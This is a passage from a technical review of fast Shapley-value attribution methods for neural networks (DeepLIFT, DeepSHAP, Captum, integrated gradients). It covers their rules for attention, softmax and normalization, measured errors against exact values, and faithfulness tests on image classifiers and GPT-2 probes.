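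tangermeme also gives a way to separate missing rules from rounding. A missing rule usually leaves gaps above 0.01, while rounding leaves gaps of 0.001 or less. On a GPU, the gaps for the total number of reads rose from about $10^{-7}$ to as much as $10^{-4}$, and with double-precision numbers they fell to about $10^{-16}$ on both kinds of hardware. A gap that stays the same at double precision is therefore likely to come from a missing rule.

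Captum reports its gaps only on request, and they can be misleading too. Genomics users often apply a correction to account for each position holding only one of four letters. Captum calculated the gaps after this correction and returned values between $-2.3$ and $-3.8$ for attributions that had passed the test before the correction was applied.

### Attention, normalization and recurrent gates

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain several operations that fit the Rescale rule badly. In an attention layer, each token (a word or part of a word) has a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. The layer multiplies queries by keys to get scores, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and uses the weights to average the values. When the layer multiplies queries by keys or weights by values, both factors depend on the input.

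Captum has a rule for such products, which multiplies the change in each factor by the average of the other factor's two values. Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 3, so their product rises by 2.2. The weight gets $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$ and the value gets $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. Using ordinary derivatives at the explained input would give 1.8 and 1.6, a total of 3.4 rather than 2.2. The rule gives the exact Shapley values of the two factors. But both factors usually depend on the same tokens, so applying the chain rule can still divide the credit among the tokens wrongly.

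A softmax is harder, because every output depends on every input. Suppose two scores change from $(0,0)$ to $(1,-1)$, which raises the first probability from 0.50 to 0.88. Working through the code by hand gives these attributions for the first probability:

| Rule | First score | Second score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum, softmax as a module | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Captum, softmax as a function | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
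| SHAP's older TensorFlow code | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Exact Shapley value | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.38 |

Captum's rule for a softmax module treats each probability as if it depended only on its own score. The other two rules split the softmax into simpler steps, first subtracting the largest score from every score to avoid very large numbers. The first score is the largest on the explained input and ties for largest on the baseline, so the subtraction makes it 0 on both and it appears unchanged. All three rules pass an additivity check. Shrikumar and colleagues advise explaining the class score, which avoids the problem when the softmax is at the end of a classifier, but not in an attention layer, where the softmax is in the middle of the network.

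Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a list of values and divides by their standard deviation, both of which change with the input. Captum's source code has no rule for PyTorch's layer normalization or for its fused attention function, which computes attention in one call. It uses their ordinary derivatives instead, so the attributions generally add up to the wrong total. A programmer who writes the normalization out as squares, means, reciprocal square roots and products can use the existing rules for those steps. Batch normalization is easier because it uses a fixed mean and variance in prediction mode, which makes the operation linear. This is one reason DeepExplainer has to run the network in prediction mode rather than training mode.

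LSTMs and GRUs, two common recurrent networks, multiply their internal state by gates, which are sigmoid units that control how much of the state to keep. The rule for products covers these multiplications, but Captum cannot access the sigmoid and tanh units inside PyTorch's built-in versions, so users have to write these networks themselves. A hand-written network that calls one sigmoid module at every time step triggers the error for reused modules. Calling the sigmoid as a function avoids this in the current code, which stores a separate record for each call.

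AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) extends layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers with rules for softmax, matrix products and normalization. The rules are designed to keep the total score unchanged as it passes back through these layers. AttnLRP splits the credit for a product equally between its two factors, which matches the product's Shapley values with a zero baseline. But the method as a whole doesn't approximate the Shapley values of the network's prediction, because it has no value function that defines the output when tokens are absent.

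Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, compute Shapley values for a substitute game. They multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, set negative gradients to zero, and average over all layers. In their first version, the value of a set of tokens is the sum of these numbers for the attention from a special classification token to those tokens. This game is additive, so each token's Shapley value is its own number. Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that the results reflect the model's behavior only as far as the substitute game does.

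### Other implementations and recent changes

The main tools differ in the models they accept and in how they handle the background set:

| Tool | Models | Background set | Rule for activation functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepExplainer | TensorFlow, PyTorch | 100 to 1,000 random samples recommended | Rescale |
| DeepLiftShap | PyTorch | At least two baselines | Rescale |
| tangermeme | PyTorch | Shuffled copies of the explained sequence | Rescale |
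| ONNXExplainer | ONNX | Fixed samples, processed in advance | Rescale and RevealCancel |

ONNX is a file format for moving trained networks between frameworks and devices. An ONNX file normally holds only the forward calculation, so DeepExplainer can't backpropagate through it. *ONNXExplainer* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) adds its own backward pass, with rules for more than 25 operations. It stores the prediction and explanation steps in a single file so that a company can explain decisions as it makes them.

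ONNXExplainer also avoids repeated computation. With five baselines, DeepExplainer runs the baselines and five identical copies of the explained input through the network for each explanation. ONNXExplainer processes the baselines once in advance, then runs only one forward pass for each new input. This caching does not change the attributions. On four image classifiers, Zhao and colleagues report speed gains of up to 500 percent. ONNXExplainer also uses less memory for the same number of baselines, so more baselines fit in memory.

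DeepExplainer has changed little recently. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), version 0.48.0 added support for PyTorch's identity layer in June 2025, and version 0.49.0 added support for its flatten layer in October. Ordinary derivatives were already correct for both, because the identity layer passes values on unchanged and the flatten layer only rearranges them. The notes up to version 0.52.0 (May 2026) list no new rules for attention or layer normalization.

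Captum has changed more. In 2025, its FAQ warned that DeepLiftShap would not work properly with activation functions called as functions rather than as modules. By June 2026, the source code had rules for many operations called as functions, including ReLU, softmax, products and matrix multiplication. The custom layer in tangermeme's test uses such a call to multiply scores by probabilities, so current versions of Captum may handle it without registration.

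## How far are the fast estimates from exact Shapley values?

Few researchers have measured how far DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP or integrated gradients (IG) are from exact Shapley values, and their results vary widely. On a small network that corrects errors in a quantum computer, DeepSHAP's approximation errors did not change the interpretation. On networks with multiplicative gates, its error was up to 2.8 times that of another fast method. Most of the comparisons come from papers that introduce a competing method, and several involve unusual networks.

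### Two measures of error

The root mean squared error (RMSE) measures how far attributions $a_i$ are from the exact values $\phi_i$ in size:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (a_i - \phi_i)^2}.$$

Researchers usually average the root-mean-square error (RMSE) over many explained inputs. RMSE has the same units as the network's output, so an error of 0.7 would be tiny for a house price in dollars but large for a probability. In Example 1, Rescale gives $(1.33, 0.67)$ instead of $(1.5, 0.5)$, so the RMSE is 0.17, while the output changes by 2.

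Spearman's rank correlation ignores size and compares only the order of the features. If $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s rank by attribution and its rank by Shapley value, and there are no ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

A value of 1 means the same order, and $-1$ means the reverse order. The two measures can disagree completely, as two invented estimates for four features show:

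| | Attributions | Sum | RMSE | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Estimate A | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 20 | 2.74 | 1 |
| Estimate B | 2.4, 2.45, 2.55, 2.6 | 10 | 1.20 | $-1$ |

Estimate B has the right total and the smaller RMSE, but it ranks the features backwards.

*Scalable, Axiomatic Explanations of Deep Alzheimer's Diagnosis from Heterogeneous Data* (2021) reports a milder version of this. It compared Shapley sampling with SVEHNN, a method that passes probability distributions through the network, at 512 evaluations each. Sampling had the lower mean squared error (0.034 against 0.044) but the worse rank correlation (0.54 against 0.69).

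### What counts as ground truth

With few features, researchers compute the exact values by running the network on every subset, which takes 4,096 evaluations for 12 features and a single baseline. For images, *HarsanyiNet* limits the enumeration to 12 variables in the foreground and leaves all the others at their real values. The same approach would work for DeepSHAP on any network if the baseline differed from the explained input in only 12 features. However, it tests only the interactions among those 12 features when all the others are present.

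With more features, the usual reference is a long run of Shapley sampling, which still contains some noise. *HarsanyiNet* introduces a network that yields exact Shapley values, making it possible to gauge the noise in sampled ones. On handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, the RMSE between the two was 0.017 after 5,000 sampling iterations and 0.012 after 10,000. This drop matches the expected $1/\sqrt{K}$ decrease in sampling noise, where $K$ is the number of iterations.

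If the noise in the reference is independent of a method's error, their mean squares add, so a method with a true RMSE of 0.02 would appear to have an RMSE of about 0.026 against the 5,000-iteration reference. The noise matters little when a method's error is large, but it can hide differences between two accurate methods.

The ranking of features can take longer to converge than their estimated values. The Alzheimer's paper also trained a network to classify clouds of 16 points as the letter X or I, and computed exact Shapley values for 100 clouds. After 32,000 evaluations per cloud, sampling had a mean squared error of 0.0008, but its rank correlation with the exact values was still 0.95. A very small error can swap the ranks of features with nearly equal Shapley values.

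Some papers use KernelSHAP as the reference instead. For example, *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) runs KernelSHAP to convergence on each test example, and scores explanations on 25 datasets by Spearman correlation and cosine similarity. Neither score changes if every attribution is twice as large as it should be.

### DeepLIFT and IG on three ordinary networks

Ancona and colleagues made the broadest comparison in their 2019 paper. They tested IG, DeepLIFT with the Rescale and RevealCancel rules, occlusion (resetting one feature at a time), Shapley sampling, KernelSHAP and their own method, DASP, which approximates the effect of random subsets by passing means and variances through the network. All the methods used a zero baseline.

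| Data | Network | Features | Reference values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | Fully connected | 18 | Exact, for 100 inputs |
| DNA sequences | Two convolutional layers, average pooling, one dense layer | 200 | Sampling, for 50 inputs |
| MNIST digits | Two convolutional layers with max pooling, three dense layers | 784 | Sampling, for 50 inputs |

The first network predicted the severity of a patient's symptoms, on a scale from 0 to 176, from age, sex and 16 measurements of the voice. Computing exact Shapley values for these 18 inputs took $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ evaluations of the network per patient. DASP came closer to the exact values than IG, occlusion or either DeepLIFT rule, even when it considered only a few subset sizes. Shapley sampling and KernelSHAP became more accurate than DASP, but only after many more evaluations.

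The DNA task was Shrikumar and colleagues' motif-detection problem. Computing the reference values took about 800,000 sampling iterations per sequence, or 45 minutes in all. The mix of Rescale and RevealCancel that Shrikumar and colleagues had recommended for this task was the most accurate backpropagation method. Only DASP and the sampling methods did better. KernelSHAP needed many more evaluations than DASP to reach the same rank correlation.

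On MNIST, computing the reference values took about 6 million evaluations and four hours. DASP again beat the other biased methods by a clear margin, and the backpropagation methods produced noisier attribution maps than the methods that mask features. KernelSHAP did worse than plain sampling, perhaps because it needs more samples to estimate 784 regression coefficients at once. Ancona and colleagues suspect that its assumption of linearity is the cause, but this is doubtful because KernelSHAP without regularization also converges to the exact values for nonlinear networks.

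The paper plots the methods' errors in graphs without listing the numbers, so readers can rank the methods more reliably than they can judge the size of the errors. The MNIST scores may also make every method look more accurate than it is, because most of the image is black background. If the data code black as zero, those pixels match the baseline and automatically get the correct value of zero.

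Ancona and colleagues left out DeepSHAP because they considered it identical to Rescale when the baseline is fixed at zero. This is true for the first two networks, but the MNIST network contains max pooling, which Lundberg and Lee's original DeepSHAP handles with its own rule based on Shapley values. DeepSHAP's attributions could therefore differ from Rescale's on that network. The comparison also used only one baseline, so it does not measure the error that remains after averaging over a background set.

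### DeepSHAP on networks built for Shapley values

*HarsanyiNet* gives numerical errors for DeepSHAP. It compares DeepSHAP with FastSHAP, which trains a second network to predict Shapley values, on three tabular datasets small enough for full enumeration. The errors are RMSEs:

| Data | Features | DeepSHAP | FastSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 12 | 0.701 | 0.270 |
| Yeast proteins | 8 | 1.311 | 0.467 |
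| TV news commercials | 10 | 0.758 | 0.526 |

DeepSHAP's error was 2.6, 2.8 and 1.4 times as large as FastSHAP's. The comparison does not relate these errors to the typical size of the Shapley values, so it is hard to tell how badly they would mislead a user.

The methods were all tested on a HarsanyiNet, an architecture designed to make exact Shapley values easy to compute. Its hidden units contain AND gates, which set a unit to zero if any of its inputs is zero. These gates are particularly hard for DeepSHAP. For example, a unit might output $3a - b$ if both features are nonzero and 0 otherwise. With explained input $(1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$, the output is 2 when both features are present and 0 for every other subset, so the Shapley values are 1 and 1. A program that treats the open gate as a constant would give 3 and $-1$. These attributions have the correct sum, but their RMSE is 2,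 as large as the output. DeepSHAP's errors in the table are probably larger than they would be on an ordinary network, which has no such gates.

Wang, Wang and Inouye (2021), in *Shapley Explanation Networks*, made a similar comparison on their own architecture, the ShapNet. It consists of small modules that each compute the Shapley values of a few inputs. The shallow version has one layer of modules and the deep version has several. Wang and colleagues measured the mean absolute error per feature, divided by the sum of the exact Shapley values:

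| Data | Features | Network | DeepSHAP | KernelSHAP, 77 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 16 | Deep | 3.71 | 0.005 |
| Synthetic | 16 | Shallow | 3.88 | 0.004 |
| Yeast proteins | 8 | Deep | 0.307 | 0.015 |
| Yeast proteins | 8 | Shallow | 0.516 | 0.013 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | Deep | 0.120 | 0.037 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | Shallow | 0.058 | 0.022 |

On the deep Yeast network, DeepSHAP's average error per feature was 31 percent of the total attribution. With eight features, an equal share of that total would be only 12.5 percent. KernelSHAP was about 20 times as accurate, and in a separate timing test on a network with 16 features, it took only 1.6 times as long as DeepSHAP. Speed is a weak reason to use DeepSHAP when there are so few features.

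The synthetic results are harder to believe. The target was the sum of the squares of 16 numbers between $-0.5$ and 0.5, plus their product and some noise. The product is never larger than about 0.000015, so the target is almost perfectly additive, and a network that fits it well has very weak interactions. Yet DeepSHAP's average error per feature was almost four times the whole change in the output. KernelSHAP's error was tiny relative to the same change, so the denominator isn't the problem. It seems more likely that DeepSHAP mishandled the ShapNet's internal calculations.

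The measure is also flawed because the sum of the Shapley values, which is the change in output, can be close to zero or negative, making the "error" huge or negative. For 100 untrained deep ShapNets, Wang and colleagues report an average DeepSHAP error of 0.00003 with a standard deviation of 5.23. Errors that are never negative could not have such a small average and such a large standard deviation, so positive and negative values probably cancelled in the average. The same may have happened for the two classification datasets, in which case the true errors are larger than those in the table.

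### DeepSHAP and GradientExplainer on ordinary networks

*On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) reports a more favorable result for networks that take error signals from a quantum computer as input and predict whether a stored bit has flipped. The test compared DeepSHAP with the exact calculation on 14,000 inputs to a dense network with 12 input bits, using the same 1,000 background samples for both. Exact values take little compute here because 12 bits have only 4,096 possible combinations, and every hybrid input is one of them.

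The paper compares how the Shapley values of different bits correlate. DeepSHAP seemed to give more credit to the patterns left by hook errors, in which one fault spreads to several parts of the quantum code. The overall interpretation stayed the same, and the paper concludes that DeepSHAP is reliable enough for this purpose. This supports using DeepSHAP to find patterns over thousands of predictions, but it is weaker evidence that single explanations are accurate, because a correlation over many inputs can look right even when individual attributions are wrong.

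The *BONES* benchmark (Napolitano and Cagliero, 2024) covers both GradientExplainer and DeepExplainer. Its networks for tabular data are ordinary classifiers with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units. Napolitano and Cagliero report that neural methods were consistently better than Shapley sampling and KernelSHAP on a dataset with six features.

This conflicts with the other comparisons, but the conclusion combines accuracy with running time, and the neural group also includes FastSHAP and DASP. The plot behind that conclusion rescales the errors so that the best method scores 1 and the worst scores 0, which can make a trivial difference look large. Another plot compares each feature's Shapley values over the whole dataset, where errors on individual inputs can cancel. The benchmark therefore gives little idea of the size of GradientExplainer's error, and none of the other comparisons includes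 expected gradients.

The exact algorithm of Boetius and colleagues would allow a stricter test of DeepSHAP. They list DeepSHAP among the existing estimators, but their 2026 benchmark covers only KernelSHAP and three newer sampling methods, LeverageSHAP, LinearMSR and TreeMSR. They compared these methods with exact values on networks with up to 25 features, using the mean input as the baseline. LeverageSHAP was more accurate than KernelSHAP, and LinearMSR closely matched LeverageSHAP. TreeMSR's accuracy varied greatly between datasets.

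The algorithm could also detect errors in DeepSHAP's attributions on larger networks, where it can't finish computing the exact values. On a sonar dataset with 60 features, it took 13 seconds to narrow each Shapley value to an interval no wider than 20 percent of the network's output. Any DeepSHAP attribution outside its interval would be wrong.

### Three sources of disagreement

An attribution can differ from the exact Shapley value for three reasons. Let $T$ be the quantity that a method is meant to compute, and let $L$ be the result it would give with unlimited samples. The total error is then

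$$a - \phi = \underbrace{(T - \phi)}_{\text{different target}} + \underbrace{(L - T)}_{\text{propagation bias}} + \underbrace{(a - L)}_{\text{noise}}.$$

| Method | Different target | Propagation bias | Source of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | yes | no | Too few points on the line |
| Expected gradients | yes | no | Random baselines and points |
| DeepLIFT, one baseline | no | yes | none |
| DeepSHAP, background set | no | yes | Choice of background samples |
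| Shapley sampling | no | no | Random orders |
| KernelSHAP | no | no | Random subsets |

More computation reduces only the noise.

In *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) measured the gap between IG and baseline Shapley values on ReLU networks fitted to two known functions. They trained each network on 10,000 noisy samples and explained predictions at 100 random points.

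The first function was additive, so IG and Shapley values agree on it exactly. The fitted network was not perfectly additive, which produced a gap that Feng and colleagues judged insubstantial. The second function contained interactions such as $x_3x_4^2$, a maximum and an absolute value. It produced larger gaps, but the gaps in the fitted network were not substantially larger than those in the function itself, so most of the disagreement came from interactions in the task rather than the network's imperfect fit. Feng and colleagues show the gaps in histograms but don't compare them with the size of the attributions.

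Estimates that differ from exact Shapley values can still be more accurate by another measure of importance. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025) tested explanations of networks trained to reproduce random logical formulas perfectly. It scored the explanations by their distance from each variable's causal responsibility, which depends on how many other variables would have to change before that variable decided the outcome. On general formulas with ten variables, the distance was 0.105 for IG and 0.109 for DeepLIFT, but 0.269 for exact Shapley values. A method that moved closer to the Shapley values would probably have scored worse on this test.

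Gradient methods can be noisy too. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) calculates IG exactly for ReLU networks by dividing the line from the baseline to the input into pieces on which the network is linear. On classifiers for small color photographs, the usual numerical approximation had a mean relative error of 25 to 45 percent. This error is separate from the gap between IG and Shapley values, and a comparison that uses too few points on the line will combine the two.

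**Propagation bias.** Bias sets a limit that sampling can eventually beat. If one random order gives a contribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, then sampling $K$ orders gives a typical error of $\sigma/\sqrt{K}$. It matches a method with bias $b$ when

$$K = \frac{\sigma^2}{b^2}.$$

In Example 1, feature $a$ adds either 1 or 2 depending on the order, so $\sigma = 0.5$. Rescale's bias is $1/6$, and nine random orders are enough to match it. (With two features, of course, running both possible orders gives the exact answer.)

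Each random order takes more evaluations as the number of features grows, so fast methods have the greatest advantage when there are many features, but their bias is also hardest to measure then. A fast method can also be much less accurate than sampling. In the test with 16 points, occlusion used 17 evaluations and had a mean squared error of 16.1, while sampling used 512 evaluations and had an error of 0.034.

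### Which networks make the bias large?

Boetius and colleagues warn that estimators can be inaccurate when a network is highly nonlinear or its features interact strongly. For DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, a single unit shows when this matters. Take $\text{ReLU}(10a + b - c)$ with explained input $(1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$, and raise the threshold $c$:

| Threshold $c$ | Output | Exact Shapley values | Rescale | Error per feature, as share of output |
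|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | $(10, 1)$ | $(10, 1)$ | 0% |
| 1 | 10 | $(9.5, 0.5)$ | $(9.09, 0.91)$ | 4% |
| 5 | 6 | $(5.5, 0.5)$ | $(5.45, 0.55)$ | 1% |
| 10 | 1 | $(0.5, 0.5)$ | $(0.91, 0.09)$ | 41% |

With $c = 0$, the unit is linear over all the hybrid inputs, and Rescale is exact. With $c = 10$, the unit fires only if both features are present, so their Shapley values are equal, but Rescale gives $a$ ten times as much credit as the other feature because its weight is ten times as large. The absolute error is the same at $c = 1$ and $c = 10$, but it matters far more at $c = 10$ because there is little output to divide between the features.

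Bias is therefore likely to be large in networks that detect combinations of unequal features, such as a strong and a weak DNA motif that must occur together. It can also be large when positive and negative paths nearly cancel. In $\min(a,b) = a - \text{ReLU}(a - b)$, for example, an error in dividing a large intermediate value between $a$ and $b$ becomes an error in dividing a small output. Multiplicative gates cause bias for both reasons, since they make one input's effect depend entirely on another.

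The bias should be small when most units stay on or off across the hybrid inputs, or when the features act almost independently. Network size is a poor guide to the bias. Boetius and colleagues trained networks with between 1 and 32,768 hidden units to recognize poisonous mushrooms, and found that the number of steps their exact algorithm needed depended mainly on the complexity of the learned function. A wide network that has learned a simple function may be easier to explain than a small one that has learned a logical rule.

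None of these comparisons varied depth, thresholds or interaction strength while holding the rest of the network fixed, so the predictions about DeepSHAP's bias rest mainly on small examples like the one above. The evidence is most limited for transformers. Napolitano and Cagliero test DeepExplainer and GradientExplainer on an image transformer, but they score the explanations by adding and removing parts of the image, not by comparing them with exact Shapley values.

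## How do the fast methods fare on tests of faithfulness?

An attribution is faithful if it gives high scores to the features a network relies on. Researchers can test this without computing Shapley values, by changing the features a method ranks highly and measuring how the output responds. DeepSHAP has done well on several such tests, but the results depend on how the test changes the features. Few of the tests isolate the effect of errors in approximating Shapley values.

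### Removing the top-ranked features

Chen and colleagues use ablation tests, in which they replace features one at a time, from the largest positive attribution to the smallest. After each replacement, they record the mean output over many explained inputs. A good ranking makes the output fall quickly. In a separate run, they replace the features that have negative attributions, which should make the output rise.

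The test uses only the order of the features, so it can't detect every error. In Example 1, Rescale's attributions differ from the exact Shapley values, but both rank $a$ first, so they get the same score.

The test result also depends on the value that replaces each feature. For $f = a + b$ at $(3,2)$ with a zero baseline, the Shapley values are 3 and 2, so $a$ ranks first. If the test replaces features with their means, 2.5 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, replacing $a$ lowers the output by only 0.5 and replacing $b$ lowers it by 2. The ranking looks wrong because the test and the attributions use different reference values. Sarpong and Commey trace many apparent failures of attribution methods to unstated choices like this one.

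Replacement can also create inputs unlike any in the training data. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, point out that a network may be unreliable on partly masked images, so a fall in its output may not mean the masked pixels were important. A variant called ROAR avoids this by retraining the network on the altered images, but it then evaluates a different network from the one the attributions describe. In ROAR's published results, integrated gradients (IG) did worse than a random ranking.

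### Ablation tests of DeepSHAP

Lundberg and Lee ran an early masking test in 2017, following a design by Shrikumar and colleagues. They masked 20 percent of the pixels in images of an 8, using each method's attributions to choose pixels whose removal should make a classifier predict a 3. Over 20 images, masking changed the classifier's relative odds more when the attributions were closer to Shapley values. The test compared SHAP with LIME, which fits a linear model to a network's outputs on altered inputs but doesn't use the weights that yield Shapley values. It also included two versions of DeepLIFT, the newer of which was designed to approximate Shapley values better. However, the methods explained different quantities, since the SHAP and LIME attributions were for the model's final output and the DeepLIFT attributions were for the layer before the softmax.

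Chen and colleagues later compared DeepSHAP with LIME and two Shapley estimators, KernelSHAP and IME, on three chains of models:

| Output explained | Features replaced | DeepSHAP's speed | DeepSHAP's ablation results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of a tree model that predicts mortality | One at a time | About 100 times faster than the others | Best for negative attributions, close to the best for positive ones |
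| Tree model using image features from a convolutional network | Top 10% of pixels | About 10 times faster | Better than KernelSHAP and LIME, similar to IME |
| Chain of fraud, credit and bank models | Top 5 of 22 features | About 10 times faster than LIME, and several orders of magnitude faster than KernelSHAP and IME | Close to the best, much better than LIME |

The loss test used data from 1,000 people in the NHANES surveys. Features with positive loss attributions had made the predictions worse, and replacing them reduced the average loss. Ordinary output attributions could not identify these features, since the loss increased whether the replaced features had positive or negative output attributions. But this test provides little evidence about neural networks, because DeepSHAP only combined TreeSHAP with a rescaling step for the loss.

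The image test is more relevant. Chen and colleagues trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits, removed its output layer, and passed the remaining 100 features to a tree model that recognized zeros with 99.8 percent accuracy. They explained five images at a time against 100 baselines and repeated the test with 20 different sets of images. Each of the other methods used 100,000 samples.

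DeepSHAP outperformed KernelSHAP in this test, but this does not show that biased attributions are more faithful than exact ones, because KernelSHAP's attributions were not exact. The journal version of Chen and colleagues' paper describes KernelSHAP and IME as unbiased estimators, but their estimates still contain sampling noise. Chen and colleagues also suspect that KernelSHAP's default regularization, which introduces bias, affected some of its attributions. IME performed about as well as DeepSHAP.

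In the credit test, the bank's model had an AUC of only 0.681, and just one of the three models was a neural network. For ordinary networks, Chen and colleagues cite earlier ablation tests on digits and small photographs, in which DeepSHAP was fast and performed well.

### Methods that ignore later layers

An attribution can't explain a network's decision if it stays the same when the last layers change. Sixt and colleagues found this failure in many methods that replace the gradient with their own backward rules. These include deep Taylor decomposition, the equivalent version of LRP (the $\alpha\beta$-rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$), and guided backpropagation, which passes back only positive gradients.

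The LRP version passes back only positive shares of relevance, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The final map therefore hardly depends on which class the user wants to explain.

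A small example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60 percent of its relevance to the matching unit below and 40 percent to the other:

| Layers passed | Explaining the first class | Explaining the second class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $(1, 0)$ | $(0, 1)$ |
| 1 | $(0.6, 0.4)$ | $(0.4, 0.6)$ |
| 2 | $(0.52, 0.48)$ | $(0.48, 0.52)$ |
| 3 | $(0.504, 0.496)$ | $(0.496, 0.504)$ |

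After three layers, the two classes have almost the same explanation. Negative shares can prevent this. If each unit instead passes 150 percent to the matching unit and $-50$ percent to the other, the explanations after two layers are $(2.5, -1.5)$ and $(-1.5, 2.5)$. Each still sums to 1, but the two are easy to tell apart.

Sixt and colleagues tested the methods on a small network and two large image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 200 images for each. In one test, they compared each method's map for the correct class with its map for a random class, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. The failing methods scored very close to 1, and the others between 0.4 and 0.8. In another test, they replaced the network's weights with random ones, starting from the last layer. The failing methods still produced similar maps after this process had reached the convolutional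 layers.

DeepLIFT passed these tests. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately, but its linear rule lets them mix, because a negative weight turns a negative contribution into a positive one. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT failed too. LRP's basic rule also passed, as expected, because it equals gradient × input in ReLU networks.

A common combination, which uses the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the $\alpha\beta$-rule in the convolutional layers, helped only partly. On VGG-16, the later layers could strengthen or weaken whole regions of the map but could not change the details within them.

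*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets the failing methods' maps as representations of the input information that the network uses, rather than as scores for each input.

Chen and colleagues take DeepLIFT's success as evidence for DeepSHAP, which uses the same Rescale rule. IG and expected gradients use ordinary gradients, so the rank-one argument doesn't apply to them. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) tested expected gradients, under the name GradientSHAP, by resetting ten random layers of several image classifiers. The average absolute correlation between the maps before and after the reset was at most 0.23. Sampling noise may explain part of this change, because IG doesn't use random sampling and its maps changed less on every network.

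Passing these tests is only a minimum requirement. Random numbers that change whenever the weights change would pass as well.

### Interventions inside a language model

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared attributions with the effects of changing a language model's internal features. The model was GPT-2 Small, which dates from 2019 and has 124 million parameters. They obtained the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal values as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. Ideally, each feature has one recognizable meaning. Their autoencoder had 32,768 features for the seventh layer.

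Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive. One was linear. The other took 116 of the features, had one hidden layer of 32 ReLU units, and was right 73.5 percent of the time. They explained the ReLU probe with DeepExplainer, IG and gradient × input.

They then increased one feature at a time at the last token of the text, ran the rest of GPT-2, and measured how much this changed GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table shows how well the attributions agreed with each other and with these effects, as rank correlations over the 116 features. The importance column compares absolute sizes, and the direction column also takes signs into account.

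| Method | Agreement with DeepExplainer | Agreement with IG | Effect: importance | Effect: direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepExplainer | 1 | 0.617 | 0.279 | $-0.157$ |
| IG | 0.617 | 1 | 0.278 | $-0.046$ |
| Gradient × input | 0.418 | 0.804 | 0.197 | $-0.031$ |

After correction for multiple tests, only the importance results for DeepExplainer and IG remained significant. When Xie and Al-Moubayed changed the features at every token instead of just the last one, the importance correlations ranged from 0.152 to 0.210, and none was significant. They conclude that agreement between attribution methods is not evidence that they have found the causally important features.

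However, the attributions describe the probe's predictions, while the experiment measures effects on GPT-2's choice of words. It therefore doesn't test how faithfully the methods explain the probe. The probe may rely on features that GPT-2 hardly uses for this choice, in which case even perfect attributions for the probe would correlate poorly with the effects.

The results are also weak evidence about how DeepExplainer and IG differ as algorithms. Xie and Al-Moubayed explained the ReLU probe's pre-sigmoid score. Because the probe has only one hidden layer, the Rescale rule and IG agree exactly on that score when they share a baseline. DeepExplainer averaged over 100 background samples while IG used their mean, so the choice of baseline accounts for nearly all of the disagreement.

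Another problem with the direction results is that the attributions in the table are averages over 2,000 sentences. For the linear probe, a feature's average attribution is its weight times the difference between its mean in those sentences and its mean in the background set. Both sets are random samples from the same dataset, so the difference is mostly noise and its sign means little. The linear probe's raw weights avoid this problem, and they predicted the direction of the effects much better, with a correlation of 0.410 compared with $-0.054$ for the attributions. DeepExplainer's averages for the ReLU probe are probably noisy too, since by efficiency they add up to the small difference between the probe's mean outputs on the two samples.

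Attributions for individual sentences avoid this averaging. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested them on 100 sentences by setting features to zero. Among the features active in each sentence, DeepExplainer's attributions for the ReLU probe had an average correlation of only 0.077 with the size of the resulting effects and 0.094 with their direction.

They also edited 100 pairs of sentences so that the cause of the change in sentiment was known. After they added a short clause such as "it was wonderful", the linear probe's attributions distinguished features that had changed from randomly chosen ones with an AUC of 0.792. When they deleted the only sentiment word, the AUC was 0.520, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. GPT-2's word preference moved in the expected direction for 77 percent of the deletions, so the deletions usually affected the model. The AUC for deletions may have been low because a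 deletion changes many features slightly.

### Finding the object in an image

Another kind of test compares attributions with regions that people have marked in an image. Cedro and Chlebus did this for 11 image classifiers with 6.9 million to 303 million parameters. If the marked region contains $K$ pixels, their main score is the share of the $K$ highest-ranked pixels that fall inside it. A random ranking would score, on average, about the fraction of the image that the region covers.

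| Images | Average share marked | GradientSHAP | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 | 0.181 | 0.198–0.233 | 0.201–0.235 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.297 | 0.325–0.356 | 0.328–0.358 |
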